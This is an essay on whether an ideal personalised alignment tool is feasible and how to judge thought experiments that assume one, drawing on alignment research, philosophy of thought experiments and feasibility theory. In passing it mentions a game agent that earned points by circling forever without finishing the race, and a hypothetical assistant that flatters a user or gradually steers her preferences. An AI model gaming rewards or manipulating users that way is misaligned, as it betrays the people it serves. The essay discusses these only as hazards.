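# Ideal personalised alignment tools: whether they are feasible, and how to judge a thought experiment that assumes one

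## What an ideal personalised alignment tool would have to do

Alignment means making an AI system behave in keeping with human goals, preferences or values. It involves the technical problem of building principles into a system so that it reliably follows them, and the normative problem of deciding which principles to build in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes this distinction but warns against relying on it too heavily, because the training method engineers choose may limit which values they can encode.

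Developers have mostly aligned each model once, for all its users. Personalised alignment instead adapts an AI system's behaviour to the values or preferences of one user. Chatbots already do a little of this when they store a user's preference for short answers. Some proposals about AI go much further and assume a tool that completely and correctly understands what one person values and acts on it without error. Nobody has built this ideal tool, and even describing it takes some care.

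### One model for everybody, or one for each person

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the pieces before it, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalised alignment as the adaptation of a model's outputs to an individual user. The distribution becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where $U_i$ stands for the user, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. The definition excludes choosing the closest fit among ready-made models, because those models haven't been adapted to the individual. It also doesn't require that users would, on reflection, endorse what they get. An assistant that has adapted to someone's weakness for flattery would satisfy it, so an ideal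 tool has to do much more than personalise its outputs.

The usual method works differently. Annotators compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model (a second model that predicts which answer people prefer), and the language model then trains to score well on it. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the pooled preference as an average over individuals:

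$$\pi_s(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{u}[\pi_p(y \mid u, c)]$$

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple case in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model that reproduced this split exactly would be direct 60% of the time and would give a random user the wrong style 48% of the time. A model that maximises the pooled reward is direct with everyone. This lowers the overall error to 40%, but all the errors now fall on the users who prefer caveats, who get the wrong style every time.

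Conditioning on the user removes this trade-off, at least where one person's answer does not disadvantage anyone else. Guan and colleagues, like Gârbacea, keep a boundary common to all users, such as harmlessness, and let personal preferences decide only what happens inside it.

### Aligned with what?

The tool has to match "what the person values", which can mean several different things. Gabriel distinguishes six, and they soon diverge in practice. For example, a nurse might ask an assistant to list the reasons for leaving her hospital job.

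An assistant aligned with her instructions lists only reasons to leave. The same literalism ruined King Midas. Gabriel's modern example is an artificial agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling forever and never finished the race. An assistant aligned with her intentions considers that she is trying to make up her mind and gives her both sides, but intentions can be based on a mistake or aim at harm.

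Revealed preferences are the ones people show through their behaviour. The nurse has turned down two offers from other hospitals and volunteers for extra shifts, so the assistant advises her to stay. But she may love the ward or merely dread interviews, and her behaviour fits both explanations. Gabriel adds that people who have had few chances in life often adapt by wanting less. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing alignment work nonetheless relies heavily on revealed preferences, for example by giving people what their clicks suggest they want.

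Informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. Somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences that the assistant observes to work these out. If her pension improves sharply in four months, for example, the advice is to wait until then and leave. If the target is her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her, and night shifts are wrecking her health, she should leave now. Gabriel defines values as what the individual or society thinks the agent morally ought to do. If she believes that nobody should leave a ward short of staff, the advice is to stay until the hospital finds a replacement.

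The six targets lead to six different replies, and greater accuracy does not help choose between them. Gabriel leans towards values, or more precisely towards principles that combine the other targets. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It defines them more narrowly as the criteria people use when making choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. With this definition, a researcher can at least ask the nurse which criteria she used in a particular choice.

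### Five requirements

Once a target is chosen, an ideal tool would still have to learn what the person values, settle which version of those values counts, act on them faithfully, keep up with changes in them without steering those changes, and show that it is doing all this. A tool can fail at any one of these and still do the other four. If it fails at one of the first four, it cannot show that it succeeded there, so the last requirement then means keeping an honest and open account of what it does.

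A tool fails at learning if it fills in the nurse's record from her age, sex and occupation, because the entries then describe an average nurse of forty-five, and she may be very different. It fails even if it has a sensible rule for which wishes count, follows the record exactly, revises it as her circumstances change, and publishes how it arrived at each entry. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this kind of demographic guess and found that it did worse than methods that used people's own measured values.

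Even with all the data it needs, the tool would still have to decide which version of the user to obey. Suppose a nurse tells it on Sunday never to send a resignation letter that she has written after a night shift. At six on Thursday morning, after a night shift, she tells it to send one. A tool that obeys the newest wish would send the letter, but it has no good reason to prefer Thursday's instruction, even though it has recorded and understood both. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, treats this as the fundamental difficulty of delegating to AI agents. Classical theory assumes that the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is a single thing. Schrage disagrees, and thinks the hard question is which principal a faithful agent serves.

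A tool can fail to act faithfully through incompetence alone. Suppose it has correctly recorded that a woman values evenings with her children above pay. It negotiates a new contract for her, misses a clause about weekend duty, and afterwards logs the error honestly. Language models show a mild form of this gap between having a record and using it. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave a model a person's complete value profile, its answers matched that person less well than when the prompt contained only the values relevant to the question.

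An ideal tool would also have to handle changes in a person's preferences. If it kept using the preferences the nurse had at thirty, she would probably notice. She would be less likely to notice if, over two years of conversation, it kept describing ward work favourably until she came to prefer it. The tool would record each change accurately and act on it, so an auditor who checked on any given day would find a perfect match. Kirk and colleagues point to a related problem in recommender systems, the software that picks films or posts for people, where a person's tastes can grow more uniform over time.

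Finally, the tool would have to provide evidence that it works. If it did everything else flawlessly but offered no such evidence, the nurse could not tell it from a product that flatters her well. She would have no good reason to rely on it, even though she could safely do so. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, sketches a "personal advocate", an AI agent that bargains on its principal's behalf, and calls designing and evidencing such an agent the hardest part. Sosebee (2026), in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, quotes him on this and considers the alignment of AI to individual values largely unsolved.

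### How present systems personalise

The simplest method is to put a description of the user in the prompt before each question. This may be a value profile, which records how strongly a person holds each of a fixed list of values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take theirs from a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, and subtract the person's average from each score. For every question, a language model rates each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies this rating by the person's score and puts the top two values in the prompt. Suppose the nurse scores +0.8 on security and +1.2 on caring for others, and her question makes security central and caring partly relevant. Security then comes out at 0.8 and caring at 0.6. If she scores −0.4 on achievement and the question makes it central, the prompt also lists achievement as something to play down.

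Memory carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. Long histories soon become unwieldy, so some systems condense them. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, PersonaMem-v2, which produces a compact record that people can read.

Two other methods change the model's internal computation. Activation steering works on the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Engineers run the model on pairs of examples, one that expresses a value and one that does not, and add the difference in activations, called a steering direction, back in while the model writes. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that engineers train while the original model stays fixed, often with a technique called LoRA. An adapter can belong to one user, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh train one adapter and compute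 one steering direction for each value. The system then selects which ones to switch on for each user.

Per-user reward models change the scoring used in training. In Guan and colleagues' simple version, the system rates a response on several dimensions, multiplies each rating by a weight from −1 to 1 for how much the user likes that dimension, and adds up the results. If a user's weights are +0.8 for warmth and −0.5 for length, a warm, long answer rated 1 on both gets 0.3, and a warm, short answer rated 1 for warmth and 0 for length gets 0.8. Most studies hold those weights constant, although the same person may want a professional tone at work and sympathy at home. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), personalisation by training also needs a lot of data from each user, can overfit to that user's habits, and takes more computing than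 prompting.

These methods mainly concern learning and acting, though a readable memory helps a little with showing. None of them has a rule for what to do when a user's wish on Sunday conflicts with their wish on Thursday.

### The preference synthesizer and three other imagined tools

The preference synthesizer, zhukeepa's idea, would serve a group. Pace and zhukeepa discuss it in *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion*, an April 2024 conversation on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. Zhukeepa describes the idealised version as a "magic box" that takes in people who disagree about how to coordinate, such as how to govern their society, works out a synthesis of their preferences, and explains it to each person in a way that person finds agreeable.

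Zhukeepa cautions that synthesis would probably unfold over time, and that a box that produced it instantly might not be possible. People would also have to be willing to admit error. A creationist who believes the earth is 6,000 years old may not like what the box recommends for the local school. The synthesizer therefore corrects some of people's current views before combining them. It also relies on something like moral realism, the position that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. Without that, zhukeepa says, some values might be irreconcilable. Pace objects that the computation remains unspecified. He mentions a colleague's app that talks to a group of friends and picks a restaurant for them, but choosing a restaurant rarely requires anyone to change their worldview.

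Three other proposals are useful to compare with it. The first is Krier's advocate. The second, *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019), would give each person a simulated world, so that nobody has to merge values with anybody else. The third would align a machine with the values a person would hold after ideal reflection, which are closely related to Gabriel's informed preferences. Each depends on stipulations, which are things a thought experiment assumes without showing that they are possible.

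| Proposal | What it stipulates | What its source concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference synthesizer (Pace and zhukeepa) | A synthesis exists for people in conflict, and a machine can find it | The instant version may not be possible; some people will dislike the result |
| Personal advocate (Krier) | A tireless, highly competent agent, loyal to one person, that deals with millions of others in real time | Its model of the person is never perfect |
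| Personal universe (Yampolskiy) | Somebody has solved the extraction of each person's values | Value extraction is itself difficult at present |
| Values after ideal reflection (Gabriel, on informed preferences) | There is an answer to what the person would want if rational and informed, and a way to find it | Harmful aims can survive full information |

Yampolskiy assumes that the tool has already learned what it needs to know about the person. Krier assumes much less about what the tool knows, but a great deal about how well it can negotiate.

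### Unbuilt, idealised, infeasible, impossible

People easily confuse these four words, which can lead to bad arguments. A tool is unbuilt if nobody has made it, however easy or hard it would be to make. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* sketches one unbuilt tool, "guardian angels", which would flag when users may be about to do something they would seriously regret and help them think it through. These systems would rely on near-term AI and are meant to reduce errors, not to be perfect. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, envisions agents as faithful representatives that continuously align to our preferences. These agents are unbuilt too, but being "faithful" and aligning "continuously" is a more demanding standard than reducing errors.

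A tool is idealised if its description assumes something false of any real tool, such as that it never makes mistakes. Abstraction is milder because it only leaves a feature out. For example, a proposal that omits the tool's cost is an abstraction, while one that assumes the tool is free is an idealisation.

A tool is infeasible if people who tried to put it into use would probably fail, or would not keep it in use, so feasibility comes in degrees. A tool that needed a recording of every conversation in someone's life would be physically possible, but many people would presumably refuse it or soon switch it off.

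The ideal tool is unbuilt and idealised by definition, but that does not settle whether it is also infeasible or impossible. Technical impossibility means that something lies beyond present means, though better machines might one day achieve it. Deep impossibility means that it would break a law of nature or of logic. For example, no synthesizer, however advanced, can give two sisters sole ownership of the same house. When zhukeepa grants that instant synthesis might not be possible, he does not specify which kind he means.

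## When a thought experiment may assume a capability nobody has

Zhukeepa's magic box may be impossible, but people might still learn something by imagining it. Physicists and philosophers have long reasoned about things nobody could build, and argued about when this is legitimate. The answer depends largely on the purpose. Imagining a perfect tool can help someone understand a problem without giving anyone a reason to act as if the tool will be built.

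### Thought experiments as arguments

In *On Thought Experiments*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) holds that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Whatever we learn from one comes from its premises, including the unstated ones, and from the steps that lead to the conclusion. Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket works equally well with a wooden bucket or a leather one, because nothing in the argument depends on the material. Norton has yet to find a scientific thought experiment that he cannot rewrite as an argument.

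Norton shows why this helps with a puzzle about special relativity, the theory in which moving objects shrink along their direction of travel. Somebody cuts a rod out of a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot left behind, and sends it gliding towards the slot at an angle. For an observer on the plate, the moving rod is shorter than the slot and passes through. For an observer moving with the rod, the slot is the one moving, so it should be too short and the rod should get stuck. These predictions contradict each other, which seems to show that moving objects don't shrink. Norton writes out the steps and traces the contradiction to the false premise that the two observers' descriptions are the same except that rod and slot swap places. If the rod and slot are parallel for the observer on the plate, they are tilted relative to each other for the observer moving with the rod, and the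 tilt lets the longer rod through the shorter slot.

James Robert Brown disagrees, arguing in *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?* that some thought experiments give us insight into nature without relying, even implicitly, on observation. He thinks a few of these let us perceive laws of nature directly, while also destroying one theory and establishing its replacement. Norton replies that the rod and slot thought experiment appears to do exactly that, but gives the wrong answer. Brown points out that we trust our eyesight even though it is sometimes wrong too. But nobody has even a rudimentary account of how a person would perceive a law of nature, so nobody can say when this perception has failed. Brown would have to find the mistake in the rod and slot by looking for the false premise, as Norton did.

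Few philosophers accept everything Norton says, especially his claim that thought experiments are nothing more than arguments. To judge proposals about AI, we only need the more modest claim that people who want to persuade others with an imagined tool should be able to write down their premises. Suppose a hospital manager says that if every nurse had an ideal tool, the tools could agree on the rota among themselves, so the hospital should abolish the monthly staff meeting. Her argument is roughly this:

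1. Every nurse has a tool that knows what she values and acts on it faithfully.
2. Such tools can settle the rota without a meeting.
3. The hospital holds the meeting only to settle the rota.
4. So the hospital should abolish the meeting.

The third premise was hidden and may well be false, since nurses might also use the meeting to complain about the manager. The first premise is false at present. Its falsity would not matter if the manager only wanted to know what the meeting is for, but she wants to abolish the meeting.

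### Teletransportation

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that scans his body on Earth, destroys it, and radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica seems to remember Parfit's life and has the cut he got shaving that morning. It's unclear whether Parfit has travelled to Mars or died. In a second version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and can talk by video to the replica, who promises to look after his children and finish his book.

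The teletransporter is useful because it separates things that normally go together. One theory is that a person survives if enough of their brain does, and another is that they survive if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. The two theories almost always give the same answer in ordinary lives. Parfit notes that they would give different answers about actual people only if somebody began to teletransport them.

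The distinction between technical and deep impossibility is Parfit's. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) classes teletransportation as technically impossible, although he thinks that copying a brain exactly will "obviously remain impossible". A technically impossible machine is therefore not necessarily one that engineers will build some day. Parfit also thinks that deeply impossible cases can be worth considering. He cites Einstein, who asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at the speed of light, which is impossible under the laws of nature. Parfit thinks that whether impossibility makes a thought experiment irrelevant depends on what the experiment is supposed to show.

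The philosopher W. V. Quine was more suspicious, doubting that words like "same person" have any force beyond what our past needs have given them. If he is right, they may not apply to unprecedented situations. Parfit answers that most people who imagine the machine have strong beliefs about whether they would survive, and that these beliefs are about themselves, not their words. He also argues that many of these beliefs are false, so the imagined case is a way to find out what people think, though they may be wrong.

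Kathleen Wilkes attacked such cases in her book *Real People* (1988). *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains that she wanted thought experiments to follow the rules of laboratory experiments, where the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Philosophers who imagine people splitting in two don't usually mention how often this happens, what becomes of marriage, or how a university copes if it can double in size within days. Readers fill in these gaps differently, so nobody can tell whether a verdict comes from the splitting or from whatever the reader added. Wilkes also thought that biology rules out splitting in our world, and that a world where it happens might be so different that we wouldn't know what to say about anything. She recommended that philosophers study real cases instead.

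Teletransportation does fairly well by Parfit's standard. His replica has to share his memories and character, and it isn't obvious that any law of nature forbids that. A replica that was exact down to the last particle would be harder to defend, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state.

Parfit's thought experiment does less well by Wilkes's standard, although this depends on the question. Someone who wonders "Am I about to die?" hardly needs to know about Martian institutions. But Parfit also imagines that he committed a crime before the scan, and that a judge sentences the replica for it. Most of us would consider this outrageous. We might feel differently in a society where criminals regularly copied themselves to escape prison, and Parfit doesn't tell us whether his imagined society is like that. He accepts part of the objection, agreeing that our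 concepts may not apply if we imagine away the natural facts they presuppose.

The philosopher Simon Beck has suggested, as a compromise, that far-fetched cases may refute a theory of personal identity but not support one. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* rejects his reading of Wilkes. His rule also doesn't seem to answer her, since a gap in a case's background can spoil a refutation as easily as it can spoil support for a theory.

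Descriptions of an ideal AI tool have similar gaps. A nurse who has such a tool has an advantage in negotiating her pay if her employer doesn't have one, but she may lose that advantage if the employer gets one too. It also matters whether a court could order the release of the tool's information about her. People who say they would welcome the tool have probably assumed answers to these questions without noticing, and two people who disagree about it may have imagined different tools.

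### "Assume the AI knows your values"

Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealisation helps to find assumptions of this kind. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), O'Neill writes that reasoning idealises, rather than abstracts, when it depends on people or things having a feature that they may lack. Such reasoning doesn't apply to those that lack the feature.

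O'Neill's example is John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or aims in life. He also suggests that we think of these people as heads of families, which assumes that one member of a family can speak for the others. The theory therefore leaves out a wife whose interests conflict with her husband's, and the question of whether the family itself is just. O'Neill objects that idealisation of this kind passes for abstraction, so the theory seems to apply to everyone while covertly excluding people who don't fit the ideal and then making them look defective.

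"Assume the AI knows your values" can be either. Suppose somebody argues that even if an AI knew every nurse's values, the nurses couldn't all have Christmas night off, because some have to look after the patients. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI learned their values, how long that took or what it cost, so it merely abstracts from these things.

Suppose somebody argues that an AI may resign on a nurse's behalf without asking her, because it knows her values. This assumes that the AI is right about her values and that she has settled values for it to know. She may not have them if she orders something on Thursday and forbids it on Sunday. The argument therefore idealises the user as well as the AI. The idealisation of the user is easier to miss because the argument seems to be only about what the AI can do.

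Some philosophers think the distinction between abstraction and idealisation is too flimsy to be useful. Holly Lawford-Smith objects that leaving a feature out amounts to asserting that it is absent. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, replies that this contradicts O'Neill's account of setting something aside. He also rejects a common misreading, on which idealisation adds something good and abstraction removes something bad. If we imagine a world without slavery, we could say either that we added freedom or that we removed domination. A better check is to put the missing feature back and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, if the AI sometimes misjudges people, the nurses still can't all have Christmas night off, but the case for resigning without asking no longer holds.

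### Maxwell's demon

Sometimes an assumption that looks like a harmless abstraction leaves out what the assumed ability would require. The best-known example is a being that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1867, later called a demon, whose "faculties are so sharpened that he can follow every molecule" (quoted in Norton, 2016, *The Worst Thought Experiment*). The demon guards a small door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. He lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber heats up and the other cools. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that nobody can get useful work out of a gas at a single temperature merely by sorting its molecules.

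In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and looks to see which half the molecule is in. He then lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half and lift a weight, while heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature constant. The molecule's space doubles from $V/2$ to $V$, and the work he gets is

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{k_B T}{v}\,dv = k_B T \ln 2$$

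where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, which is tiny, but the demon can repeat the cycle as often as he likes.

*Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1998) traces how earlier attempts to limit violations of the second law led to Szilard's proposal that the demon must produce entropy to acquire information and use memory. Entropy is the quantity that the law doesn't allow to fall overall. In the version that later physicists discussed, finding out which of $n$ equally likely states a system is in produces at least $k_B \ln n$ of entropy. The demon distinguishes two states, so he produces at least $k_B \ln 2$. At temperature $T$, this minimum corresponds to $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, which equals the work he gained.

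This turned out to put the cost in the wrong place. As *Entangling Disciplines* (2025) describes, Charles Bennett showed in the early 1980s that the demon can measure at an arbitrarily small cost. The trouble comes afterwards. Each time he looks, the demon stores "left" or "right" in his memory. The memory is finite, so sooner or later he has to wipe it, and Rolf Landauer had already argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives this as

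$$Q \ge k_B T \ln 2$$

where $Q$ is the heat that the demon releases for each bit he erases. Erasing is like turning a row of coins to heads: afterwards nobody can tell which ones used to be tails. So the demon loses whatever he gained as soon as he clears his memory. Maxwell's description had granted him his knowledge without mentioning where he would keep it.

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, argue that neither answer works. As Norton restates their dilemma, either the demon and the gas together form a normal thermal system or they don't. If they do, the demon certainly fails, but only because the physicist assumed at the start that it would. If they don't, the physicist needs a new principle that guarantees the demon's failure, and independent grounds for believing that principle. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*,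 considers this the objection "of greatest merit" among the main ones to Landauer's principle. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) disputes the role of erasure and attributes the entropy increase to measurement, as Szilard did.

A thought experiment that assumes an AI knows someone's values grants it knowledge in much the same way, and may also leave out the work and problems involved in getting that knowledge. The person might have to spend many hours answering questions, the questions might change the answers, and somebody would have to store an intimate record where thieves couldn't get it. But critics can also go wrong, as Szilard may have done when he argued that the demon must produce entropy. He may have been right about that and wrong about which step produces it. And a critic who argues that the ideal tool must fail somewhere, because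 no machine can really know a person, has assumed the conclusion, which is the problem Earman and Norton describe. Measuring how much people's answers change when someone rewords the questions would be more convincing.

### Unlimited computing power

Computer scientists often assume an impossible resource on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, defends this practice, which he calls unbounded analysis. He argues that if we couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand it.

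In chess, for example, a program with unlimited computing power could follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and then work backwards to find the best first move. No real computer could finish this calculation. But the procedure defines what "best move" means, so engineers looking for shortcuts know what they are trying to approximate.

The same exercise is harder with an ideal personalised tool. Suppose a computer has unlimited power and a complete record of a nurse's life, and a programmer has to make it print out what she values. The programmer would have to decide whether to count her wishes on Sunday or her wishes on Thursday, and more computing power wouldn't help with that, because part of what's missing is a definition of the task.

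Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, made a different case for thought experiments in 2022. AI systems can acquire new abilities as they grow, so anyone who only extrapolates from today's systems will probably miss some of what the next ones do. He therefore treats thought experiments as one reference point among several, alongside evidence about current systems. His argument justifies taking an imagined system seriously as a possibility, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the system is.

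In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Adam Shimi worries about the opposite assumption, that an AI's power is limited. He observes that engineers usually work within bounds. A bridge has to bear a certain load, and most guarantees in cryptography assume that the attacker has limited computing power. Nobody yet has a useful bound on how powerfully future AI systems could act on the world. Shimi says that assuming one because it makes the proof work is "not an argument, just a wish," though he accepts that researchers may find a bound, enforce one, or solve the problem without one.

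Yudkowsky's advice and Shimi's are compatible because they put the unlimited power on different sides of the problem. Yudkowsky gives it to the person trying to solve the problem. That makes the problem easier, so if it is still unsolvable, it is also unsolvable with less power. Shimi refuses to assume limits on what a solution has to withstand, because those limits would also make the problem easier, and solving an easier problem doesn't show that the researcher has solved the original one.

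### Four uses of the same assumption

Most stipulations about an ideal tool have one of four uses. Depending on the use, the tool may have to be feasible, possible, or only coherent, meaning that its description doesn't contradict itself. Suppose a ward has ten nurses, all of them want Christmas night off, and four have to work.

| Use of the stipulation | Example from the ward | What the tool has to be |
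|---|---|---|
| Isolating one factor | If the tools removed every misunderstanding, would the nurses still quarrel? | Coherent, with a clear background |
| Granting a point to an opponent | Even with perfect tools, somebody has to work | Coherent |
| Setting an upper bound | No tool can give more than six nurses the night off | Possible, if the bound is to show what people could achieve |
| Recommending action | The tools will settle the rota, so abolish the meeting | Feasible |

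Parfit isolates a factor when he separates a person's memories from their body. If the quarrels on the ward continued after every misunderstanding had gone, something else would have to be causing them, probably the shortage of free nights. Isolating a factor only works if everything else stays the same. If the imagined tools also made the nurses more patient, nobody could tell which change had ended the quarrels.

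A speaker can assume a tool for the sake of argument without believing in it. A nurse can tell the manager, "Suppose it knew every one of us perfectly. Four of us would still be here on Christmas night." But the tool she assumes has to be coherent. If the manager claimed that it could give all ten nurses the night off and also keep four of them on the ward, anything would follow from the claim, so the nurse's reply would prove nothing.

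An upper bound can be correct even if nothing ever reaches it. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat released in erasing a bit, and so a maximum on efficiency. Bennett notes that in practice almost all data processing releases far more heat than this. Six free nurses is likewise the maximum for any tool. But if only a deeply impossible tool could arrange six, the best achievable number is lower, and a manager who plans for six will get fewer.

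A thought experiment must meet the strictest conditions when it is used to support a recommendation. The tool it assumes has to be feasible, which is a matter of degree, and has to be available before the decision depends on it. Critics object on similar grounds to the ticking-bomb case, in which people defend real torture by imagining a prisoner who certainly knows where the bomb is.

### Granting the tool and relying on it

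Only the manager's argument requires the tool to exist, even if the nurse describes the tool in the same words. The nurse argues that a problem would remain even with a perfect tool, while the manager argues that we should now do Y because the tool would let us do X.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that abolishing the meeting saves the hospital 100 hours of staff time a month if the tools work, and costs it 50 hours of sorting out mistakes if they don't. If $p$ is the probability that they work, the expected saving is

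$$100p - 50(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than one third. At a probability of 20%, the hospital loses 40 − 20 = 20 hours a month on average. The manager can't get around this by describing the tool more vividly or by showing that its description is coherent. She needs evidence about $p$.

The nurse doesn't need any. If the tools never arrive, four nurses still have to work on Christmas night. She has granted the manager the most favourable assumption available, and a tool that makes mistakes won't create more free nights than a perfect one. But she does have to check that the problem isn't caused by the tools being perfect. If she had argued that perfect tools would bargain so hard for their owners that nobody would ever swap a shift as a favour, she couldn't assume that worse tools would cause the same problem.

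Her argument also establishes less than the manager's would if it worked. It shows that a perfect tool wouldn't be enough to give everybody Christmas night off, but not that the hospital should refuse a fairly good tool, which might still improve the rota on the other 364 nights of the year.

People can easily slide from one kind of argument to the other. The manager might begin by asking what the staff meeting would be for if everyone's wishes were already clear. That is a good question, and asking it only requires that the tool be coherent. She might find that the nurses would mostly use the meeting to talk about pay, and that it is hardly needed for the rota. But if she then cancels next month's meeting, she needs tools that work by then.

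## How to judge whether an unbuilt tool is feasible

Before she cancels the staff meeting, the hospital manager needs to know how likely the tools are to work, but she can't test them because nobody has built them. Political philosophers have the same difficulty with proposals such as open borders or nuclear disarmament, and they have worked out in some detail what it means to call such a proposal feasible. Engineers have methods for judging a particular machine before it is built.

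### Hard and soft constraints

Roughly, a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from this idea and propose two tests. A categorical test rules some proposals out, and a comparative test ranks the rest. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the categorical test as a condition on probability. An outcome $O$ passes if somebody has an available action $A$ that gives it any chance at all:

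$$P(O \mid A) > 0$$

Only a hard constraint can bring this probability down to zero. Logic and the laws of nature constrain everyone forever, and anything that would violate them is deeply impossible. Other hard constraints are temporary or apply only to some people. Someone who speaks only English can't hold a conversation in Portuguese this afternoon, but she can enrol in a class now and hold one next year.

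The comparative test looks at how large the probability is, assuming that the agent takes the best action open to her:

$$\text{feasibility of } O = P(O \mid A_{\text{best}})$$

Soft constraints lower this number without reducing it to zero. They include the economy, institutions, culture and other people's unwillingness to help. The agent's own unwillingness doesn't count, because otherwise people could escape their obligations by not wanting to meet them. Lawford-Smith thinks the comparative test is the more useful one in politics, since few serious proposals break a law of nature.

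Both tests depend on who the agent is. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard where the grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union can pick them all in time, but a single worker can't. A crowd of strangers could too if they got organised, but they aren't an agent until they do. In the same way, an ideal tool might be feasible for a large AI company and infeasible for a hospital. If ten companies could build it only by pooling their research, and they refuse, none of them can build it.

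Lawford-Smith also requires the outcome to last. The hospital could reach the outcome and still fail this requirement if the nurses switch their tools off after a fortnight because they hate being recorded.

David Wiens objects that money, institutions and technology have hard limits too, and that whatever people spend on one goal they can't spend on another. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that some financial limits can be hard while others are soft. He also thinks we should assess the feasibility of one goal at a time. To know whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday, he doesn't need to check that he could also cook every other dish he likes. Competing goals matter later, when he decides what to do. So if the hospital could afford either the tools or two more nurses, the tools are feasible, though the manager may do better to hire the nurses.

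### Succeeding if you try

Something can be feasible even if it is unlikely to happen. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy, although you will almost certainly never do it. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that something is feasible for people when they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. *Feasibility* (2016) describes a graded version, in which an action is more feasible the more likely someone is to succeed if they try it.

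Southwood has since turned against this account. In Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, a concert pianist called Alarice has a pathological aversion to the tune "Chopsticks", which she associates with something terrible from her childhood. She would play it easily if she tried, so the account implies that playing it is feasible for her, even though she can't bring herself to try. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects more generally that such accounts overlook whatever stops people from trying.

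Zofia Stemplowska suggests asking whether any incentive could get the person to try. Suppose a nurse refuses to let a tool record her conversations. If any conceivable payment or threat would get her to agree, she is merely unwilling and the recording is feasible; otherwise it is infeasible. This test seems to give the right answer about Alarice, although Southwood doubts that anyone can specify the relevant incentives without first deciding which actions should count as feasible.

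Southwood also argues that flukes aren't feasible. A blindfolded player could conceivably hit the bullseye a hundred times in a row, so the feat passes Lawford-Smith's categorical test, but it would be silly for the player to deliberate about whether to do it. Southwood concludes that calling an action feasible marks it as fitting to deliberate about. How likely success must be may depend on the stakes. A 60% chance that the tools will work might be enough for the manager to consider a trial rota, but hardly enough for her to consider letting the tools resign on people's behalf.

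Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, answers that people use judgements of feasibility not only to decide what to discuss but also to compare options, make predictions and assign blame. Before blaming a company that promised the tool and never delivered it, we would want to know whether it could have succeeded by trying. The manager wants a prediction, so she also has to know whether anybody will try. If there is a 50% chance that some company makes a serious attempt and a 60% chance that a serious attempt succeeds, she has only a 30% chance of getting her tools. That is below the one-third chance at which abolishing the meeting breaks even, although the tool is fairly feasible.

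Southwood's *The feasibility issue* lists some common mistakes. People call a proposal infeasible because it is unlikely, or because they think it is wrong. They also swap one proposal for another, for example by calling a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they mean a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. Someone could make this last mistake about an ideal tool. Perhaps nobody can build a tool that identifies a nurse's values without asking her anything, but it doesn't follow that nobody can build one that identifies her values.

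### Exploratory engineering

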